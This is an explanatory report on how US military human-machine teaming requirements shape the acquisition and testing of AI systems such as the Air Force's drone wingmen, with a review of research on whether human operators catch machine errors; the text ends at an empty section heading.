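# How military human-machine teaming requirements shape the procurement and oversight of AI systems

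## What is human-machine teaming, and how does a military buy AI?

Human-machine teaming is an arrangement in which people and AI systems each do part of a task and adjust to each other. Armed forces now write such partnerships into their strategies, specifications and contracts. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes an October 2026 flight in which the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built by Anduril, and software on the jet turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The jet belongs to the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. The Air Force wants these aircraft to fly beside crewed fighters, extend the fighters' sensors and weapons, and take on risks that would otherwise fall to pilots.

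The division of labour between human and machine is clearest in the use of weapons. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, officials promised that the decision to release a weapon stays exclusively with a human operator. In the same statement General Dale White, who manages critical major weapon programmes for the Pentagon, praised the aircraft for running the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible because the pilot sets the parameters and decides to shoot, and the aircraft then carries out the firing sequence within them.

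The other half of the definition, adjusting, is harder to see in the October flight. The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or tasks the drone performed, or whose autonomy software it carried, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The software responded to the pilot, but outsiders cannot tell whether the pilot ever changed a plan because of something the drone did.

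Human-machine teaming is easy to confuse with remote control, supervision and advisory tools. Under remote control, a person flies the machine from somewhere else and commands its movements directly. The F-22 pilot instead sent the YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions and left it to work out the rest, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Under supervision, the machine does nearly the whole job while a person watches and can step in. Anduril markets its Altius drones roughly this way, although its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each engagement, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). An advisory tool analyses and recommends, and people do everything that follows.

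Some real systems don't fit neatly into one of these categories. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes a flight of more than four hours in which an operator at a ground console sent mission-level commands to General Atomics' YFQ-42A, the other aircraft in the programme. That looks closer to supervision than the F-22 case does, since the operator had no fighter of their own in the formation. Scale AI promotes AI agents as teammates that propose courses of action to commanders. Under the definition above, such an agent is an adviser until it carries out part of the plan itself, which Scale AI also envisages. Just Security's analysis warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, so the word "teammate" in a brochure is weak evidence of how the work is divided.

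### Loops, and what US policy tests instead

Public discussion often sorts these arrangements by whether a human is in, on or out of the "loop". With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person monitors it and can halt it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to operator-supervised weapons, and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous weapons.

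The match is only approximate, and the US does not use these phrases as its test. Its test comes from *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive that binds the Department of Defense as policy. The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, and it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) states explicitly that this does not require a human in the loop. Someone has to judge the conditions in which the weapon will fight and choose to send it, but after that it may act on its own.

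People use these phrases loosely. *Skunk Works makes history*, a New Atlas report on an earlier F-22 demonstration, describes the pilot as "on the loop", supervising the drone. The Air Force calls its drone wingmen semi-autonomous, which means "in the loop" in the Congressional Research Service's scheme. Both labels can be right, because the first refers to flying the drone and the second to choosing its targets. A contract or speech that promises "a human in the loop" therefore doesn't specify which decision the human makes.

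### From need to fielding

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since late 2025, traditionally buys equipment in a fixed order. It first identifies a need and writes a requirement, then secures a budget line, awards a contract, tests the equipment, approves it to operate, and fields it.

A need arises when a military service or commander sees a gap. For the Air Force, the gap was partly about cost. Crewed fighters have become too expensive for it to buy in large numbers, and New Atlas puts the estimated cost of a drone wingman at about a third of a conventional fighter's. The service then writes a requirement, a formal statement of what the system must do, which the department uses to fund, contract for and test the system. The service's own leaders approve most requirements. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior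 officers, used to check many of them, but in August 2025 the department's leaders told it to stop validating the services' own documents as far as the law allows. That moved much of the checking into the service that wants the equipment.

A military need can also be defined by starting from an existing product. Hegseth's innovation memorandum of January 2026 set up two channels to industry, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. One channel starts from the joint force's main operational problems. The other, run by the Defense Innovation Unit, starts from products that companies have already built and helps programme offices adopt them.

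The service then proposes a budget line, which the Pentagon's comptroller and the White House fold into the president's request. The armed services and appropriations committees review the request, and Congress decides whether to fund it. For fiscal 2027, the Air Force asked for $996.5 million to procure Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), plus $150 million in advance procurement for 2028, Airforce Technology reports. It was the first time the service had sought money to buy these aircraft as well as develop them.

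A programme office then runs the competition and manages the contract. It reports to a portfolio acquisition executive, who is responsible for a group of related programmes. Congress created that post in the defence act for fiscal 2026 to replace program executive officers. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth has since added another layer for drones by ordering a "direct reporting" portfolio manager to cover unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Outside checks at this stage come mostly from rival companies, which can protest a contract award to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

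In June 2026 the Air Force awarded the CCA production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril, and it bought the software separately. *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (Military Times, 2026) reports that six companies won places in a six-year pool, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) began the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The Air Force plans to name a primary software provider by summer 2027 and will pay the full licence fee only if a company delivers a capability "aligned with warfighter needs and feedback".

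According to Aerotech News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025), companies run their own developmental tests, government evaluators at Edwards Air Force Base in California test the aircraft independently, and an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada judges whether it is useful in operations. For major programmes, a Pentagon official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees operational testing and reports on it to Congress. The Air Force now involves operators earlier. In the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, officials describe airmen from the unit flying sorties with the YFQ-44A alongside the test wing, so that experimentation shapes tactics before the design settles. Early use should expose poor interfaces sooner. But the people who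 assess the aircraft will already have spent months helping to develop it, so the independent evaluators matter more.

Software needs an authority to operate before it can run on military networks. A designated official weighs the cybersecurity risk and grants or refuses it. Weapons and radios need other approvals as well. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, an official release reproduced by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, lists four approvals that have slowed the fielding of counter-drone systems: the authority to operate, permission to use radio spectrum, the weapons safety review and the legal review. The recent order it describes requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who refuses a request must record the reason and send it to a joint task force, and if an approver has not acted within 30 days, the requester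 notifies the secretary's office. The order covers only counter-drone equipment, and its details may have changed, since Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports a revised text in November.

Each service decides whether to field a system, but certain autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding. Congress checks afterward through an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon must submit until the end of 2029. The Air Force expects to have 500 combat-ready Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) by 2032, out of an eventual 1,000.

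The CCA programme did not follow this sequence. The Air Force signed production contracts about four months before an F-22 pilot directed the YFQ-44A in flight, and roughly a year before it expects to choose the main supplier of the software that lets the aircraft work as a teammate. There is a case for this order, since the service had already run government-owned autonomy software on both prototypes and can improve software after the airframe is built. But the department will have committed itself to the aircraft before anyone can test the final combination of pilot, aircraft and software.

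Several legal routes allow still more overlap:

- The software acquisition pathway is a procedure for programmes that consist mainly of software, with frequent releases and lighter paperwork than a weapon programme needs.
- The middle tier of acquisition covers prototypes and near-ready products that a programme can finish or begin to field within about five years.
- Other transaction agreements are contracts outside most of the ordinary procurement rules, mainly for research, prototypes and the production that follows a successful prototype.

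ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026. The instruction calls for use of the software pathway and makes other transactions and commercial solutions openings the default ways to solicit software. Commercial solutions openings are broad calls for commercial proposals to solve a stated problem.

### Three policies at once

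Teaming is one of three policies that apply to programmes like this. General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2025 that CCA would "optimize warfighter performance through human-machine teaming". The second is the modular open systems approach (MOSA), which means designing a system from separable parts with published interfaces so that another supplier can replace a part. The Air Force owns a reference architecture for CCA, a set of interfaces and rules that lets it move autonomy software from one aircraft to another and avoid depending on a single vendor.

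The third policy is commercial adoption. The September instruction requires components to look to existing, open-source and commercial software before they develop or acquire something new, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

Each policy is sensible on its own, but together they conflict. Teaming depends on a person learning how a particular machine interprets orders and where it goes wrong. Modularity makes it easy to replace that machine's software with a competitor's, and commercial adoption brings in products that their makers update on their own schedule. A pilot could therefore have to learn to work with what is effectively a new partner in the same aircraft.

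### The January 2026 memorandum

The strongest push on the last two policies comes from a six-page memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, he orders the department to become an "AI-first" warfighting force and describes military AI as a race. To become AI-first, he says, units should rebuild their processes as they would have designed them with today's AI, rather than just add AI to existing work.

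Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are meant to set the example. Three concern warfighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting, Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it), and Ender's Foundry speeds up simulation. Two concern intelligence. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours, and Project Grant is meant to make deterrence more dynamic. The other two serve the whole department. GenAI.mil gives three million staff access to commercial models, and Enterprise Agents builds a method for automating office work. Each project has a single leader who must show progress monthly, and the first demonstrations by users were due within six months.

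Hegseth also gave orders that apply well beyond the seven projects. He tied future funding to measures of use and told programme managers to enforce modular architectures. He required the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. He also created a board that can waive requirements not set in statute.

The sentence most relevant to safety is under the heading "Speed Wins", where Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means how well a system's behaviour matches what its makers or users intend. In that sense, he was accepting some misbehaviour in order to move faster. He may instead have meant agreement among offices and policies, since he uses "align" that way elsewhere in the memorandum. The research meaning seems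 more likely in a document about AI models, but the text is ambiguous.

Hegseth does not mention human-machine teaming or human judgement over the use of force anywhere in the public text. The word "human" occurs once, in a quotation about "human flourishing". Soldiers appear as users, whom the department should give AI quickly and ask for feedback within days. Even the passage on "Responsible AI" deals with ideological "tuning" and suppliers' limits on military use.

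The omission did not repeal anything, and Directive 3000.09 still required human judgement in weapon design. However, Hegseth told the department's AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum, and in June President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive itself (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The memorandum also has a Classified Annex, which was sent separately and contains its own special initiatives. It is not publicly known whether Hegseth addressed human control there.

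## What does a teaming requirement ask of an AI system?

Hegseth's memorandum does not define human-machine teaming, so engineers and contracting officers have to define it for each programme. Teaming becomes a requirement once someone writes down what the machine must do for the person working with it, under what conditions, and what counts as failure.

This work falls under human systems integration, which means designing equipment together with the people who will operate and maintain it, so that the whole performs well at a reasonable lifetime cost. In the Department of Defense, it includes staffing, training, safety and human factors engineering (fitting displays, controls and procedures to human abilities). DoD Instruction 5000.95 is devoted to the subject. The department's general engineering rules, *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2020), also require frequent validation of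 features and usability with end users "under defined operational conditions" and make engineers responsible for managing human systems integration risks throughout a programme's life. SAE International's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) sets out what contractors must plan and do on defence programmes. It numbers each "shall" statement so that a programme can keep some and drop others.

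These rules mostly govern how a contractor does the work. Without a requirement that covers the machine itself, a company could plan the integration, consult users on schedule, complete the paperwork and still deliver a drone that doesn't alert its pilot when it has lost track of a target.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found that developers had made little use of human systems integration in designing human-AI teams, largely because much AI development happens in research settings and civilian industries where the discipline is uncommon. When the Pentagon adopts commercial AI, it is therefore getting products from the industries least likely to have done this work.

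### From a phrase to "shall" statements

Walker, Dominguez and colleagues, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE and the Air Force Research Laboratory, found that military acquisition wasn't systematically applying the large body of research on how people work with automation. They rewrote the findings as requirements, hoping developers would be more likely to use them. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) expanded the result into a handbook with ten themes, including observability (can the person see what the machine is doing?), directability (can the person redirect it?) and calibrated trust (does the person know when to rely on it?). The guide has no official force, but it shows how teaming can be written as a specification. The last column of the table below lists what someone would still have to decide before running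 a test.

| Part of the partnership | Wording in McDermott and colleagues | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Division of tasks | "shall understand its role and the tasks for which it is responsible" | Which tasks, and who takes each one when the plan changes |
| Display | "shall provide information about the automation's goals, status, actions, progress, processes, difficulties, and responsibilities" | Which of the seven the operator needs, and when |
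| Warning of limits | "shall communicate to the operator if its abilities do not match the task context" | How to stage a mismatch, and how many missed warnings are too many |
| Time to intervene | "shall direct attention with enough time to allow the operator to intervene effectively" | How many seconds, and what else the operator is doing |
| Handover | "shall allow the human to operate manually if the automation fails" | How fast the operator must regain control, and after how much practice |
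| Workload | "shall monitor metrics of human performance that indicate when human users are becoming overloaded" | Which metrics, and what the machine does about it |

Training is missing from the table because a supplier can't provide it through software alone. McDermott and colleagues warn designers that people monitor a highly autonomous system poorly when they get little manual practice. A requirement for manual takeover therefore commits the buyer to training hours and the supplier to a control. The National Academies committee says operators may also need training to correct their expectations of an AI teammate, which a one-off course on the controls won't do.

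McDermott and colleagues present the general statements as starting points and warn that some contradict each other, because no single system should satisfy them all. For example, one requires that the machine never remove the operator from the command role, while a separate piece of design advice suggests giving the automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. Another general statement requires the machine to behave predictably "under all circumstances", which no tester could confirm.

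To make the general requirements specific, an analyst interviews at least three to five experienced people in each role and sorts their answers by theme. For an autonomous telescope, a general rule about redirecting the machine's tasks became two capabilities, changing the scan pattern and intervening if the machine started to close the dome. In interviews for an Army planning tool, someone wanted to override the software's route analysis because a dry creek bed might be impassable after three days of rain, a specific need that a programme office would be unlikely to think of without asking.

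A similar exercise for a drone wingman might produce this: "The aircraft shall alert the pilot at least 20 seconds before it leaves its assigned area, in 95% of trials, while the pilot is manoeuvring." The numbers are invented, and the right ones would have to come from trials. But with a requirement this specific, a supplier knows what to build and a tester knows when to fail the aircraft. Under the table's wording, "enough time", they would be left to argue about how much is enough.

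Warnings of the machine's own limits are probably the hardest part to specify. The National Academies committee notes that most work on military requirements assumes software that performs the same way at every use, so engineers can fairly easily establish whether and when it meets a requirement. That assumption fails for machine learning, because a neural network can struggle with data only slightly different from its training data. The operator may then have to take over work that nobody assigned to them. A warning requirement helps only if the system can detect unfamiliar conditions, and it may be bad at this. The committee also found that research on explaining AI had served developers much more than the people who use it under time pressure.

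### The component can pass while the team fails

A requirement can apply to the AI component or to the human-machine team. A component requirement might set the share of threats that the AI must detect. A team requirement sets what the AI and its operator must achieve together, such as the number of correct decisions per hour.

Suppose an AI examines 1,000 objects, of which 50 are threats. It finds 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 5% of everything else, which gives 45 true alarms and 47.5 false ones on average. An operator checks every alarm before passing it on and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones, so 40.5 get through. If the operator also rejects 80% of the false alarms, only 9.5 of those get through, and 81% of what passes is correct. If the operator is rushed and rejects only 30% of the false alarms, 33.25 get through and only 55% of what passes is correct, even though the AI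 meets the same specification in both cases.

The operator also can't recover the five threats that the AI never flagged. Adding the 4.5 that the operator wrongly rejects, the team misses 9.5 threats out of 50 whether the operator is careful or hasty. (In practice haste would probably change how many true alarms the operator rejects too. Experiments on operators' behaviour come in the next section.)

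Specifying correct decisions per hour can also mislead buyers, because the measure can reward hasty checks. Suppose a careful check takes 30 seconds and a hasty one takes 10, and a decision counts as correct when the operator accepts a true alarm or rejects a false one.

| | Careful operator | Hasty operator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, out of 92.5 alarms | 78.5 | 54.75 |
| Share of passed alarms that are correct | 81% | 55% |
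| Correct decisions per hour | about 102 | about 213 |
| Wrong decisions per hour | about 18 | about 147 |

The hasty operator makes twice as many correct decisions per hour, but also about eight times as many mistakes. A team requirement needs a limit on errors as well as a measure of output, or it will reward haste.

The requirement also needs to state the operating conditions. If only 10 of the 1,000 objects are threats, the same AI raises 9 true alarms and 49.5 false ones. The same careful operator passes 8.1 of the true alarms and 9.9 of the false ones, so only 45% of the alarms passed are correct. A supplier could honestly demonstrate the 81% figure on a test range full of targets, and a unit on a quiet border could get 45% from the same product. This is why the engineering instruction's phrase about defined operational conditions matters.

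The National Academies committee says that a team's performance does not break down into the separate performances of its members. Quandt, in *Human-AI Teaming*, a review of the committee's report, takes this as a reason to build a mathematical model of human-machine teams before integrating AI into them. Buyers can apply the principle without such a model by testing the human and the AI system together. In the committee's example, a deep-learning system for detecting an eye disease in diabetics matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, because of features of the clinics that its developers discovered only in the field.

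McDermott and colleagues report a military case from July 2017 in which expert users evaluated Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for controlling several uncrewed vehicles at once. Users could follow what the software was doing while it planned. But it started some group manoeuvres by itself without showing why, and vehicles with failed sensors carried on until an operator noticed. A test of the software's route planning would probably have missed both problems.

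### What buyers have written since 2025

Recent public notices are much more exact about machines than about teams. In 2026 the Navy surveyed industry for a small reconnaissance drone that would weigh less than 20 pounds, reach 25 knots and fly for 2.5 hours, according to Military Aerospace's *Navy surveys industry for 20-pound uncrewed aircraft with modular sensor payloads*. It described the operator's role as "operator-in-the-loop control with semi-autonomous operation". In what appears to be the same notice on HigherGov, a database of government contract notices, that phrase is the whole entry under vehicle control, with no indication of which decisions the operator makes. One ground station must also handle two or more aircraft, so the operator's workload depends on how many people staff it. An early survey like this wouldn't be expected to include finished test criteria, but it did already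 include figures for weight and speed.

NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation procurement command, has asked industry about a common controller for Marine Corps drones. Its notice lists one-to-many control, simultaneous tasking and swarm coordination as alternatives under one heading. These are different jobs for the operator. Someone giving separate orders to four drones must keep track of four situations, while someone commanding a swarm deals with one group and may not know what each drone is doing.

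The most concrete teaming language comes from a $100 million prize contest run by the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) for an "orchestrator", software that turns a spoken or typed order into instructions for a group of uncrewed vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a partner in the contest, wants the human always to have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why" (DIU, 2026). This is a goal for the team, but it is hard to measure.

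The guidance to companies comes closer to a testable requirement. Under it, the software should show operators realistic information about communications and what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control", as Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) reports. The danger is that jamming cuts the link and the vehicles carry on under their last orders while the operator still believes that a new command will reach them. A tester can reproduce this by cutting the link without notice and asking operators which vehicles they still control. DIU's announcement gives no pass mark for such a test. It describes a series of sprints in which companies that fail one stage don't reach the next.

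The Air Force has gone furthest in building events around teaming. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brings companies' software to battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. A 2025 review in Aerospace America, by an aerospace engineering society's committee on teaming, reports that a June 2025 exercise cut average decision time sevenfold. Decision time is a team measure because it times people and software together. The review also reports better accuracy and solutions but gives no figures for them, which matters because speed hid the errors in the worked example.

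The notice for the July 2026 event, copied by FedOps (2026), defines decision advantage as the ability to make "better, timelier decisions than the adversary". The two-week event in Las Vegas has no adversary taking part, so organisers need a stand-in measure of that advantage. The software requirements are more definite. According to G2Xchange, which summarises government solicitations, companies' services had to connect to an Air Force laboratory's system through a specified interface and perform named tasks such as gap analysis and trade-off evaluation.

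Military organisations don't agree on whether less human intervention makes for better teaming. Aerospace America's review cites an Air Force doctrine note of April 2025, under which teaming should amplify what airmen can do. The review also describes an Army contest for autonomous vehicles and sensor networks whose teaming objective was "minimal human intervention". If an operator stepped in ten times during a trial, an Army judge might mark the machine down, while an Air Force evaluator might ask whether the interventions improved the result.

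### Why buyers leave the wording loose

One reason not to set precise numbers early is that nobody knows the best division of labour between a pilot and a drone before pilots have flown with one. Another is that a threshold set on day one could lock in a poor interface, or push suppliers to optimise for a number that turns out not to matter. McDermott and colleagues advise designers to treat a design as a hypothesis, since automation changes how operators work and makes the original analysis outdated. For projects that develop software in short cycles, they also offer a looser format, the user story ("As a planner, I want the system to provide confidence levels..."). The National Academies committee found that methods for writing requirements for machine-learning teams are inadequate, which strengthens the case against setting precise numbers early.

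The other reason is speed. DIU required companies to be ready to start testing within 10 days of selection. A buyer who judges by demonstration can skip months of negotiating a specification and drop a weak supplier without proving it breached one. Emil Michael, DIU's acting director, said of companies that fail to deliver, "If they can't, we will move on." Loose wording also lets the buyer change the human's role without renegotiating the contract.

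I would add that flexibility is cheapest for the people who decide early.

A teaming requirement without a pass mark causes problems for people who come into the process later. Testers can describe what happened in a trial, but they can't establish that the system failed. They already had few precedents. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a 2021 Institute for Defense Analyses briefing by Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, started from the premise that human-machine teams "have never undergone test and evaluation". Air Force operators and testers have since worked together on the service's drone wingmen, but that experience doesn't replace a pass mark. Congress and its auditors have a related problem, because they check programmes by comparing what the department asked for with what it got, and almost any product with a screen and an operator would satisfy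 a request for "teaming".

Hegseth's push for the newest commercial models makes this worse, because a new model may produce different alarms or explanations. Without a recorded baseline for the team, nobody can tell whether the change made the operator's decisions worse. The National Academies committee recommended tracking how software changes affect human activity and keeping a repository of incidents in which users report unexpected behaviour.

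Loose wording is easy to defend while a programme is still experimenting but much harder once it buys in quantity. McDermott and colleagues describe user stories as a possible interim step towards specific requirements. A buyer could fix the measures and test conditions first (errors passed on, time to regain control, performance with the link cut) and set the thresholds once trials show what is achievable. The existing human readiness levels rate the human side of a design from 1 to 9, and a programme could require a given level before production. This would slow the programme somewhat, mostly because it would have to collect data during trials that the services already run.

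DIU's contest shows how easily a programme can miss that step. Michael promised that companies which perform well would "move immediately into follow‑on contracts" for fielding at scale. Unless officials write the sprint criteria into those contracts, the product may never have to meet any standard beyond the demonstration. The Air Force faces a similar choice with its drone wingmen, since it has tied the full software licence fee to operators' needs and feedback. Pilots' feedback will quickly expose a cluttered display, but it is a weaker guide to missed warnings, because a pilot who never got a warning may not know there was anything to report.

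## Does a human on the team catch the machine's mistakes?

A programme office that sets no pass mark for the team is relying on the operator to notice whatever goes wrong. US policy on human judgement in weapons depends on a similar expectation. People catch some of a machine's errors, but how many depends heavily on their training, the time they have and how the system presents its advice. Researchers have only recently started to measure this with military personnel.

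Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads people to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it came from a machine. Both matter when a human is the safeguard, because an operator who rejected every recommendation would catch every mistake but also reject all the good advice.

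### Experiments with military personnel

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide, then usually received a recommendation labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers scripted the advice and made it right or wrong at random, so they measured reactions to an AI label, not the quality of any real model. For comparison, they used 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

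When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. The paper's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice. The cadets accepted the wrong advice in rounds where they could have checked the answer by eye.

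Cadets reportedly rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but these figures are probably too high. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the paper counts 516. That suggests the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right at first and kept that answer would then count as rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

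The researchers tentatively credit military education for the cadets' lower rate of automation bias. But the cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, and the two surveys ran three years apart. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). This is sensible if the description is true, but it means a supplier's exaggerated claims about testing could make good operators less careful.

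The public sample came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported by Horowitz and Kahn (2024) in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. People with the least background in AI changed their answers on an AI's advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling background and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore leave soldiers more deferential than no course. The later study only partly supports this. The cadets knew more about AI and made fewer errors than the public sample, but background in AI didn't predict errors once the researchers controlled for other differences.

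*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially when the expected collateral damage was high, as Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). More detailed information closed the gap, and the researchers found no automation bias.

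This finding is evidence against the fear that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a targeting system proposes, though Shereshevsky stresses that it comes from a single study. It doesn't settle whether people catch mistakes, because someone who is reluctant to approve strikes in general can still approve the wrong ones. Extra detail that makes people trust a machine as much as a human analyst is an improvement only if the machine is as reliable as the analyst.

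*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an Australian study, compared simulated decisions to shoot or hold fire with and without software that labels objects on a screen. In simple situations where participants trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference.

These experiments were all short. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and its design couldn't capture errors of omission. It provides little evidence of how well people would catch a mistake ten hours into a shift in which the machine had been right every time.

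### Is the team better than the AI alone?

The civilian literature is much larger and allows a stricter comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone, but on average they scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread).

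The result depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the team beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the team scored 0.54 standard deviations below it. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People sorting bird photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still less than the AI scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine.

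Results with newer models are similar so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that barely overlap with the earlier set. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, since few researchers tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, with small human audits. The uncertainty ranges of the two studies overlap, so the larger shortfall doesn't show that teams are getting worse.

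Supervising an AI agent that carries out a long task may be harder than checking one recommendation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's finished output can't reliably catch its errors, so people need to follow the work as it happens.

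In the Air Force, the machine may already be the stronger partner. In the third of the service's DASH experiments for battle managers, at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the human planners, by the Air Force's own evaluation, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, according to Breaking Defense (2026). If so, the laboratory results suggest that people who edit the machine's plans will on average make them worse. But someone still has to catch the 3% that aren't viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that algorithms in the series still proposed bad or nonsensical options. A reviewer who slightly lowers the average quality of plans could be worth having if they stop one that would kill friendly troops, a benefit that an average score wouldn't reveal.

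### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, two air defence systems that track, identify and shoot down aircraft and missiles. The systems have nearly the same settings, so on paper their operators have the same job. Operators can identify targets by hand, let the system identify threats but approve each shot themselves, or watch while it fires on its own and stop it if necessary.

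The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and for ballistic missiles it stressed how little time operators have to decide. Training emphasised rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and the human in the loop approved the engagement of a misidentified target.

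The Navy tended to favor sailors' judgment over the machine's. Several qualified people work on identifying each radar track, and can do it by hand even when Aegis is running autonomously. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning. Aegis's best-known disaster, unlike Patriot's, came from the crew's error rather than the system's. In 1988 the system on the USS Vincennes correctly showed a civilian airliner climbing after take-off. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

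Two systems are a small sample, and the manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned. Still, the two systems failed in opposite ways under nearly identical settings, and a buyer who knew only the settings could not have predicted either failure.

The crew can't catch some errors. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) describes a separate Patriot accident in which the system tracked missiles less precisely after running continuously for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but didn't prioritize it because they doubted that operators would run the computer for so long without a restart. Ding traces the accident to poor contact between Army users and the software contractors during development.

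### Why errors get past people

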